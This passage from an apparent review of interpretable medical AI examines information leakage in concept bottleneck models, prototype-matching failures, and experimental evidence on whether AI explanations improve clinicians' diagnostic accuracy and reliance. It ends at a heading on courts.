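AsymMirai's AUROC was 0.79 for predicting cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. Both differences were statistically significant, though the paper describes the performance as similar. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so at five years AsymMirai lost about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The test setup also favoured AsymMirai, because its training images came from the same collection as the test images, while Mirai's came from elsewhere.

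In return, a radiologist can see some of AsymMirai's mistakes. In one false alarm, an implant was visible in only one of the two matching images, and the model treated the difference as a sign of risk. Mirai correctly rated the same woman as low-risk.

These results come from an older generation of networks. *Mammo-FM* (2025) argues that a small image network limited both models. It rebuilt them on a stronger network trained on mammograms and their reports, and trained the new versions to reproduce Mirai's risk scores.

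### New hospitals change the ranking

Ordinary networks can also do much worse in a new place. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested Mirai on Mexican women and found a C-index, which is read much like an AUROC, of 0.63. On one make of mammography machine it was 0.55, close to chance, though with large uncertainty.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers for brain tumours on MRI scans. MedSigLIP-448 did best on the images used to choose between models, but its accuracy fell by 17.8 points to 77.6% on scans from another source. ViT-L/16 lost only 0.3 points, scoring 95.0% on those scans. Internal results therefore can't show which design is better for patients elsewhere. A hospital that chose an ordinary model by internal accuracy could lose far more accuracy than the few points that usually separate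 an interpretable model from an ordinary one.

### How a concept score leaks

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the class that the concept itself does not contain. In an invented example, a concept bottleneck model classifies moles. Surgeons drew ink marks around many of the melanomas in the training photographs, but the model's concepts do not include "ink".

1. Training rewards the model for correct diagnoses, so information about the ink would help it.
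2. The only way to pass that information to the final layer is through the concept scores.
3. Any score above 0.5 counts as "irregular border". The network can give irregular borders a score of 0.95 when there is ink and 0.60 when there is none, and be right about the border every time.
4. The final layer learns to respond strongly to the difference between 0.60 and 0.95.

If the other concepts stay fixed, the final layer might compute z = 10 × border score − 8 and turn z into a melanoma score with 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

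| Mole with an irregular border | Border score | z | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ink | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Without ink | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Without ink, after a dermatologist confirms the border | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The dermatologist only confirmed what the model had already found, yet the melanoma score rose from 0.12 to 0.88. This happened because the final layer treats a border score near 1 as a sign of both an irregular border and ink.

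Leaked information can also be medically relevant. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

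### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept ĉ and its true value c each reveal about the class y:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. In the mole example, the border score contains more information about melanoma than the border itself does, so CTL is above zero.

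A model's accuracy does not reveal this problem. On an artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that predicted the concepts and the class about 99% correctly. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's classification accuracy rose to 100% and the other's fell to about 70%. Across their datasets, these corrections generally did more harm to models with higher CTL. The correlation was between 0.54 and 0.84 on most datasets, but 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data they used. A low CTL therefore gives a dermatologist only moderate assurance.

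They found four causes of leakage:

- Training gives too little weight to the concepts.
- The concept scores can hold more detail than the labels, as when a score between 0 and 1 stands for a yes-or-no label.
- The list of concepts leaves out something the diagnosis depends on.
- The final layer is too simple for the real relationship between concepts and diagnosis.

The last cause is a problem for advocates of interpretable design, because a weighted sum is the easiest final layer to read. If the diagnosis depends on combinations of concepts, a model with a simple final layer can encode those combinations in the concept scores, where nobody can see them.

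### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Much of the evidence that concept models keep their accuracy comes from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that accuracy the concepts could explain by giving classifiers only the concepts that people had recorded for each photograph. The best of these classifiers identified 37.5% of the birds, while published concept models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, and yes-or-no labels can miss useful detail in an image, so 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy that concepts can support. But the gap is too large to attribute the extra accuracy to the concepts without further evidence.

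They then limited a model to small patches of the photograph, so that it could not use the whole bird to score the beak. The accuracy obtainable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training the limited model on species as well as concepts raised this to 55% but lowered its accuracy on the concepts from 90% to 71%.

Even the limited model often predicted concepts from the wrong part of the photograph. The usual training labels give every bird of a species the same concepts, whether or not they are visible in the photograph. The model could therefore predict the colour of a bird's wings by identifying its species from its head. Labelling each photograph separately reduced this problem.

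Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. When they blurred the relevant part of the bird, the concept's score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone reading the scores would hardly have noticed that the evidence was gone. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

Medical datasets would have the same fault if their makers took concept labels from the diagnosis. If they labeled every melanoma "irregular border" because melanomas usually have one, the concept would be little more than another name for melanoma.

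### Prototypes that match for reasons people cannot see

Prototype networks are interpretable only if the image parts they match also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this condition can fail in ProtoPNet. Their first experiment used a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They changed the brightness of some pixels by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people cannot see. The network then matched the bird's stomach to the head prototype, with an even higher similarity score, and still classified the species correctly.

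Their second experiment used ordinary JPEG compression instead of that noise, which no camera would produce by accident. They compressed the training photographs of only half the species. A test photograph of a compressed species scored as highly similar to a prototype, but the score dropped sharply when they used the uncompressed version, which looks nearly the same. The match was therefore based partly on traces of compression, although the user saw two similar parts of a bird.

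A hospital could cause the same problem by storing its images in a different format. If most of a network's cancer cases came from that hospital, a prototype that appears to show a spiculated margin might partly match the file format. The radiologist would see two spiked edges and have no reason to suspect this. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

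Barnett and colleagues had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin, which keeps prototypes from responding elsewhere in the mammogram but cannot prevent a match on compression inside the margin. *FunnyNodules* (2025) offers a more direct check. It provides a customisable dataset of lung nodules with known attributes, so researchers can count how often the chosen prototype has the right attribute. Some prototype models don't show users the matches. Of the 22 classification studies in *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, five gave no explanation based on parts or cases.

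### Can designers stop the leaks?

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts. Designers train the concept scores separately from the diagnosis and round each one to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. In the mole example, 0.60 and 0.95 both become 1, which removes the information about ink. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in such models. But a hard score can still come from the wrong part of the image, and rounding also removes useful information when the list of concepts is incomplete. Given the true values of all 18 concepts for skin lesions, a final layer classified 99.9% of cases correctly. When the researchers removed many of the concepts, its accuracy fell to 84.0%.

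Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a useful model needs some leakage. He wants to keep it from interfering with corrections. His method adds a term to the training loss that replaces the predicted concepts with their true values and penalises the model if it then gets the class wrong:

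L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x) with the true concepts c), y )

He tested it on the birds with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck classified 47.6% correctly, while a hybrid with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values classified 73.3% correctly. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model, and its classifications still improved when he corrected those concepts. For each species, the hybrid's five most heavily weighted inputs included on average 4.3 of the strict model's top five.

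This is good evidence that corrections can work despite leakage, but the hybrid's concepts still explain only part of its output. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right and the strict model was wrong, and the unnamed values are the obvious source of that gain. A doctor who mainly wants to correct the model might accept this, but a patient who is owed the reasons for a decision would get an incomplete list, which might leave out whatever decided her case.

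Parisini and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that if the available concepts cannot predict the diagnosis well, the task does not suit a concept model with that dataset. They also warn that in concept embedding models, successful corrections are weak evidence that concepts mean what their labels say. For each concept, such a model produces one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent". Training with corrections lets it put more information about the class into whichever list matches the true label. A correction then helps by making that information available, whatever the concept means. The researchers found this effect on two of five datasets, but not on the skin lesions. It cannot arise in the same way in the hybrid, where a correction overwrites a single number.

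Evidence is mixed on whether correcting a model's concepts improves medical image classification. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), experts evaluated concepts and corrections on ovarian ultrasound images unlike the training data. The concept bottleneck model performed about as well as the baselines before correction and better afterwards. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that corrections on unfamiliar images often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently help. Comparing a corrected bottleneck with an ordinary network working alone also credits the bottleneck with the expert's knowledge. A fairer comparison would give the same expert the ordinary network's output.

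### What specialists' labels cost

The best protection against misleading concepts is to use a complete list of concepts and label each one separately for every image, but this takes a lot of time. If a dermatologist needs five seconds per judgement, labelling 18 concepts on 10,000 photographs takes 250 hours. Measuring how often specialists disagree requires at least one more dermatologist to label the same photographs.

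Crowd workers recorded 312 attributes per photograph for the bird dataset, about 3.7 million judgements in total, with only one person checking each image. Hospitals can't use crowd workers to label melanoma, and specialists find detailed labelling hard too. Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on just 65 photographs for Djoumessi and colleagues, and comparing their marks showed how difficult it is to find every lesion.

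"Label-free" designs avoid the expense of concept labels by having a vision-language model score the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found that one such design leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the class from small differences between the scores. The paper's own model, which needs concept labels, showed no sign of leakage. One test was to shuffle the concept labels between images and retrain. A model that still classifies well after this must be using information other than what the concepts mean.

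Fang and colleagues tie each concept to a place in the image and report accuracy comparable to that of standard concept bottlenecks on medical benchmarks. This comparison does not show how much accuracy either design loses relative to an ordinary network.

### A benchmark that could settle the dispute

Studies usually report accuracy or leakage, and either can mislead on its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage for four concept models. One scored almost zero only because it predicts the class from the image without using its concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested its measure mainly on synthetic data and left real datasets to later work.

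A convincing benchmark would use images from several hospitals, with concepts that at least two specialists had labelled on each image. Researchers would build a readable classifier and an ordinary one on the same pretrained image network, as *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends, so that a better network could not pass for a better design. They would report four results for the same models:

- accuracy at the training hospital and at hospitals that supplied no training images
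- leakage, together with a check that the final layer actually uses the concepts
- accuracy after specialists correct the concepts on images from new hospitals
- the fall in a concept's score when realistic editing removes that sign from the image.

Prototype networks would need a different version of the last test, in which researchers change the file format or scanner settings and check whether the matches stay the same.

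If a readable model with little leakage matched the ordinary network's accuracy at the new hospitals, Rudin's proposed rule would exclude the ordinary network for that task. If readable models could match it only by leaking, hospitals would have to decide how many missed cases they would accept in exchange for explanations whose labels match what the model uses. The answer could differ between moles, which dermatologists already describe with named signs, and breast cancer risk, where part of what Mirai detects may have no name yet.

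## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

In the invented mole example, the dermatologist corrected a false alarm because she could see that the model had counted an irregular border. Real clinicians may ignore explanations, or take a neat heatmap as proof that the classifier is right. Experiments so far suggest that explanations add little to the accuracy of clinicians who already see the classifier's output. Heatmaps do not reliably stop clinicians from following the classifier when it is wrong. But most experiments are small, and many use a comparison that can't show whether explanations improve decisions.

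### The comparison that matters

An explained classifier gives a doctor both an output and an explanation. If researchers compare doctors who use one with doctors who have no AI, they measure the combined effect of both, so a good classifier will make "explainable AI" look useful even if the explanations are worthless. To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare doctors who see the output with its explanation to doctors who see the same output alone.

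*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, made by averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of the scan. The heatmap added only 0.8 of the 6 percentage points gained over working without AI, or about seven of the 875 readings, and that difference was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also went through the three steps in the same order, so even this small gain may come partly from a third look at the scan. When a heatmap led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

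Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of experiments from several fields. People made better decisions with explained AI than without AI, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no detectable effect.

News reports often give only the more favourable comparison. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. When the AI was right, the marked scans raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84. A reader who is right 80% of the time without help would then be right about 88% of the time.

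However, this figure compares explained AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how the marks themselves affected accuracy. It also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The trial included a group that saw plain predictions, which could have shown the effect of the marks, but the only comparison with that group that Yesil reports is that participants rated the marked scans as more useful.

### Accuracy, reliance, trust and satisfaction

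Even with the right comparison group, a study may measure the wrong outcome. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Trust is usually clinicians' stated willingness to depend on the system, and satisfaction is how much they like the explanation. An explanation can improve any of these outcomes while worsening another.

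Accuracy and reliance are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier is right in a share p of cases. Seeing its output raises clinicians' accuracy by g when it is right and lowers their accuracy by h when it is wrong. The overall change is:

change in accuracy = p·g − (1 − p)·h

A good explanation would increase g by helping clinicians accept right outputs, or reduce h by helping them reject wrong ones. An explanation that only makes them follow the classifier more often raises both g and h. Average accuracy then rises if the classifier is usually right, even though clinicians have become no better at spotting its errors.

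Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, measured g and h separately. They chose 18 photographs of faces, 12 that a deep classifier got right and 6 that it got wrong. They asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from these photographs, first without help and then with the classifier. They randomly assigned each geneticist to see either the classifier's predictions alone or its predictions with heatmaps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

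| Change after seeing the AI's output | Prediction alone (18 geneticists) | Prediction and explanation (13 geneticists) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Accuracy on all photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

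Wrong AI outputs did almost the same harm with explanations as without. The geneticists who saw explanations became slightly less confident when the AI was wrong, which may reflect healthy doubt, but they still followed it. The study had too few participants for any difference between the groups to be firm evidence. Unlike in many larger studies, both groups looked at every photograph twice, so the benefit of a second look could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

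The overall result also depends on how many wrong outputs the researchers include. If the classifier had been right on 95% of the photographs and the geneticists had reacted the same way, the two groups would have gained about 17 and 13 points. A study that included only right outputs would not have shown the harm.

The same arithmetic affects the brain-scan trial's main conclusion, that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently a preprint of the same trial, puts this conclusion in its title. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, so readers had four times as many chances to reject a right output as to follow a wrong one. With a worse classifier, over-reliance could easily have been the bigger problem.

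Trust can also fall when developers hope it will rise. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with a classifier that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Each participant assessed three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Lower trust was the correct response to a classifier that was wrong almost half the time, but a study that counted higher trust as success would have scored it as a failure.

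In this experiment, seeing the heatmap lowered participants' accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality, from 65.9% without help to 57.6%. Then seeing the classifier's diagnosis raised it to 72.4%. No group saw the diagnosis without the heatmap, so the study can't show what the heatmap adds to a diagnosis. It does suggest that people misread heatmaps when they have to infer the classifier's diagnosis from them. Viewing conditions were poor, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone.

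### What 51 studies found

The review by Ud Din and colleagues is the broadest summary of how clinicians respond to explanations of medical images. They searched five databases up to November 2025, found 9,305 records and included 51 studies. Of these, 37 tested attributions, 11 tested example-based explanations (such as counterfactuals or similar cases) and 6 tested concept-based explanations. Some tested more than one kind. About two thirds (33) had ten or fewer evaluators. The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome directly.

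| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ud Din and colleagues count 23 positive results for decisions, but they accepted either no AI or no explanation as the baseline, so some of these results may not show that explanations improve on AI alone. For example, they include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of it came from the AI's predictions. Some studies also measured decisions by how closely clinicians agreed with the AI, which counts over-reliance as a benefit. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because few studies checked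 for over-reliance and their results were mixed.

Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These counts add up to 52, one more than the number of studies they reviewed. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so their ratings depend heavily on sample size. A large opinion survey can therefore get a good rating even though it does not measure decisions.

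Three of the eight low-risk studies clearly compared accuracy with explained AI and with AI alone, and none found that explanations helped. Two were the studies of neurosurgeons and geneticists. In the third, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) asked 28 clinicians to assess breast cancer cases and gradually added detail to the AI's output, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the detailed versions than with the simplest output, found them harder to understand and trusted them no more.

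In a fourth low-risk study, Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 physicians in a working emergency department a classifier's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps as they read chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The study had no group that saw predictions alone, so it shows only that the system as a whole had little effect.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts show more promise than heatmaps, but the evidence for examples is weaker than it looks. The largest study, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), found that people preferred counterfactual images to LIME and another heatmap method and trusted them more. The review counts the study's 118 participants among its 861 clinicians, but they had no medical expertise. They also all saw some kind of explanation, so the study had no comparison group without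 one.

Two smaller experiments by Cabitza and colleagues measured decisions. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when the 16 participants saw similar cases. In the other, 10 participants saw arguments both for and against a diagnosis and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Both designs make clinicians compare alternatives, which could plausibly reduce over-reliance, but they need testing on far more people.

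The best comparison between attributions and concept-based explanations comes from prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated attributions poorly because the attributions often highlighted the wrong place, and a companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations for the same kind of scan and reported better understanding, trust and lesion scoring. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not account for the different results.

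The review's summaries also need checking against the original papers. It reports that the geneticists were highly satisfied with the heatmaps, but Sümer and colleagues found an average rating of −0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, and more than a third of the ratings were the lowest possible. Seven of the eleven geneticists who commented on the explained version called it unhelpful. The review also omits two of the most informative experiments, one with dermatologists and one with deliberately biased classifiers.

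### Dermatologists who read the same images twice

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report one of the clearest gains from adding explanations to an AI's diagnoses. They asked 76 dermatologists to each diagnose close-up images of 8 melanomas and 8 harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw each image with the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanomas or moles and outlined where the classifier had found it. The classifier was trained on such features, much like a concept bottleneck. An eye tracker recorded where the dermatologists looked.

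The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they classified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). This gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist on average. Thirty-four dermatologists did better in the second phase, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Among the 25 who took part on site with a dedicated eye tracker, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant in this small group.

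Seeing the images a second time could explain the gain, because all the dermatologists saw them without explanations first and with explanations second. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it unlikely to matter much, because studies in radiology have found that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The gap between the phases averaged three weeks, and the researchers did not tell the dermatologists that the images were the same.

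This makes it unlikely that the dermatologists simply remembered their earlier answers. But a second reading can help in other ways. By then they had practised the task, knew how the software worked and had already seen 16 of the AI's diagnoses. They may also have been more careful. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at 16.7 points per image in the second phase, up from 14.2 in the first, though the screen also had more to look at. Since the whole gain is less than half an image, a small practice effect could have produced it.

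The dermatologists' scores may also have risen because they followed the AI more often. In the 753 readings that Chanda and colleagues used for the eye-tracking analysis, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 644 times in the first phase and 658 times in the second. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its full test set was 86.5%, higher than theirs, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their scores even if they learned nothing from the explanations. The study's main results don't separate the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones, so they can't show whether this happened.

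The result is still worth taking seriously, because the explanations used the dermatologists' own terms and the researchers showed only the one in which the classifier was most confident. An earlier experiment by the same group showed all the explanations and found no significant gain. The new study would have been much more convincing if half of the dermatologists had started with explanations.

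The problem is worse in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), in which three radiologists read 912 CT images without help and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The paper attributes the improvement to the explanations, but the radiologists had already seen every image, and it describes no waiting period between the readings. They also never read the images with the AI's output but no heatmap. Heatmaps from a very accurate classifier can reveal its answer, so the radiologists may have benefited from the classification rather than the explanation.

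The number of images is also misleading, because they appear to be the study's test set, which came from only 24 patients with 38 images each. The gain corresponds to about 29 images per radiologist, fewer than the 38 from a single patient. The smaller gain in Chanda and colleagues' study is much better evidence, because that study had an AI-alone phase, a gap between readings and 25 times as many readers.

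### Deliberately biased classifiers

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad classifier. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States for an online experiment. Each participant reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

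After two cases without AI, the participants saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The biases were crude, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, or heart failure for anyone with a high body mass index. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so an attentive participant had a fair chance of noticing the fault.

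| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the damage from biased models by about 2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the heatmaps clearly failed to prevent most of the harm. This counts against Cinà and colleagues' hope that clinicians will use odd-looking explanations to catch faults.

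This result is compatible with the evidence that explanations help developers. The graduate students who used explanations to discover that the wolf and husky classifier relied on snow knew that their task was to judge it. The clinicians in this experiment were treating imaginary patients and saw only three biased outputs each, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A busy doctor's situation is much more like the clinicians' than the students'.

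Later research has been no more favourable to explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* summarises a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without an explanation.

Other results favour explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists with heatmaps diagnosed more accurately than radiologists who saw the same kind of output without them. But those with heatmaps also overruled wrong outputs less often. This fits the formula above. If the classifier is usually right, following it more often improves accuracy on average but reduces it on the cases where the classifier fails.

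### Timing and form

Since explanations can make clinicians follow the AI too readily, delaying them may help. According to HospiMedica, people in the *Nature Medicine* study relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view. The suggested remedy is software that asks a doctor to commit to an initial diagnosis before it shows the AI's output. This would add a step to every case, and a doctor who knows the AI's answer is coming might not think hard about her first guess.

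Another possibility is that clinicians do not look at explanations when they most need them. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, and this was equally true without explanations. Disagreement seems to make clinicians look more closely, but the dangerous cases are those where the AI is wrong and the clinician sees no reason to disagree.

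Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so an unfaithful explanation method can't account for the result.

The format of a written explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) of how radiologists use advice from language models. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. Radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the advice was a list of possible diagnoses. Doctors know this format well, which may make a wrong suggestion look like a colleague's opinion.

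### What clinicians and patients prefer

Many researchers ask clinicians which explanation they like best, and the answers vary a great deal, even among a few specialists in the same field. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed five experienced gastroenterologists several explanations of a classifier that detects abnormalities in the gut. These included Grad-CAM heatmaps, separate heatmaps for concepts such as "polyp" and "instrument", and the concept scores of Kim and colleagues.

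In the study by Storås and colleagues, one clinician preferred Grad-CAM because it was easy to read. Another would choose Grad-CAM for finding abnormalities and concept heatmaps for describing them. A third wanted concepts together with typical example images, and a fourth wanted several methods at once. The fifth wanted no explanations during a procedure and thought they would be more useful to scientists. Several found the concept heatmaps too complex for the clinic. Ud Din and colleagues wrongly cite this study as showing that gastroenterologists preferred concepts to heatmaps. Storås and colleagues conclude that none of the methods meets the requirements for clinical use yet, though all can help developers.

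One gastroenterologist raised a problem that affects faithful explanations in particular. A classifier may correctly detect disease from a part of the image that doctors don't normally consider. An accurate heatmap would then look wrong to the doctor, who might reject the correct output, and this under-reliance would reduce accuracy.

Clinicians respond better to explanations of patients' records. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals about an early-warning system that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. They showed the participants three explanations of the same prediction, which was based on seven clinical measurements. Most participants preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to understand. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, though such suggestions need care. They found Anchors, a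 method that gives short if-then rules, too superficial. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview, with further detail for those who want it.

These preferences don't show that explanations improve decisions. In an experiment by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), an AI used patients' records to predict who would need hospital care for COVID-19. Ten clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, but they went along with the AI's predictions 86% of the time whichever explanation they saw, which the researchers took as a sign of uncritical acceptance. Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report that 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six kinds of AI output.

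Patients want somewhat different explanations than doctors do. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study with clinical scenarios, both doctors and people standing in for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. This makes sense if patients mainly want to know what would have changed the result, while doctors need to judge whether the result is right. Satisfaction is also closer to the purpose of an explanation for patients, because they usually don't make the diagnosis, though a false explanation can satisfy them as much as a true one.

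### An experiment that could settle the question

Ud Din and colleagues could not combine their 51 studies in a meta-analysis because the tasks, explanations and measures differed too much. More small studies of the same kind would not change this. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, take a step in the right direction. They tested prototype explanations for estimating the age of a fetus from images and measured trust, reliance and performance separately, including whether reliance was appropriate. A decisive experiment would also need the right groups, for example:

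| Group | What clinicians see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The images only | Whether the classifier helps at all |
| 2 | The classifier's output | The baseline for judging explanations |
| 3 | The output and a real explanation | What explanations add to the output |
| 4 | The output and a dummy explanation | Whether the content of the explanation matters |

A dummy explanation for a chest X-ray could be a heatmap that looks realistic and covers a sensible part of the lung but is unrelated to what the classifier computed. If clinicians do equally well with real and dummy heatmaps, any benefit comes from having something to look at or from a greater willingness to follow the AI. Participants would have to agree beforehand that some explanations might be misleading, and researchers could use dummies only on past cases.

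Researchers should randomly assign clinicians to the groups, or have every clinician work under all four conditions in random order with different images for each. They would need to include cases where the classifier is wrong. Some of these errors should come from shortcuts, such as relying on hospital marks, because a faithful explanation is most likely to expose those. The main results would be clinicians' accuracy when the classifier is right and, separately, when it is wrong, with trust and satisfaction as background information.

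Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most existing ones. To have the usual 80% probability of detecting a rise in accuracy from 88% to 90%, it would need about 3,800 independent readings in each group. To detect a fall from 50% to 45% in how often clinicians follow wrong outputs, it would need about 1,560 readings of wrong outputs in each group. If the classifier is wrong in 5% of cases, each group would have to read more than 31,000 ordinary cases. In the laboratory, researchers can use fewer cases by including extra errors, but clinicians who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

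The last step would be a large trial in routine care. The MASAI trial of breast screening shows that such trials are possible. A similar trial could give two groups of radiologists the same classifier but show the explanations to only one group, then follow the patients to find out which decisions were right. It should run long enough to show whether radiologists stop looking at the explanations once they are used to them.

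## Do explanations help courts and the people they judge?

Nobody yet knows whether explaining deep classifiers helps judges decide better or helps defendants challenge decisions. Researchers have run far fewer experiments with judges and lawyers than with clinicians, and the best-known risk scores in court come from questionnaires and checklists rather than deep classifiers. There is better evidence on the narrower questions of whether such scores need a complex model and whether classifiers of court cases rely on the facts lawyers consider decisive.

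### What courts and police use

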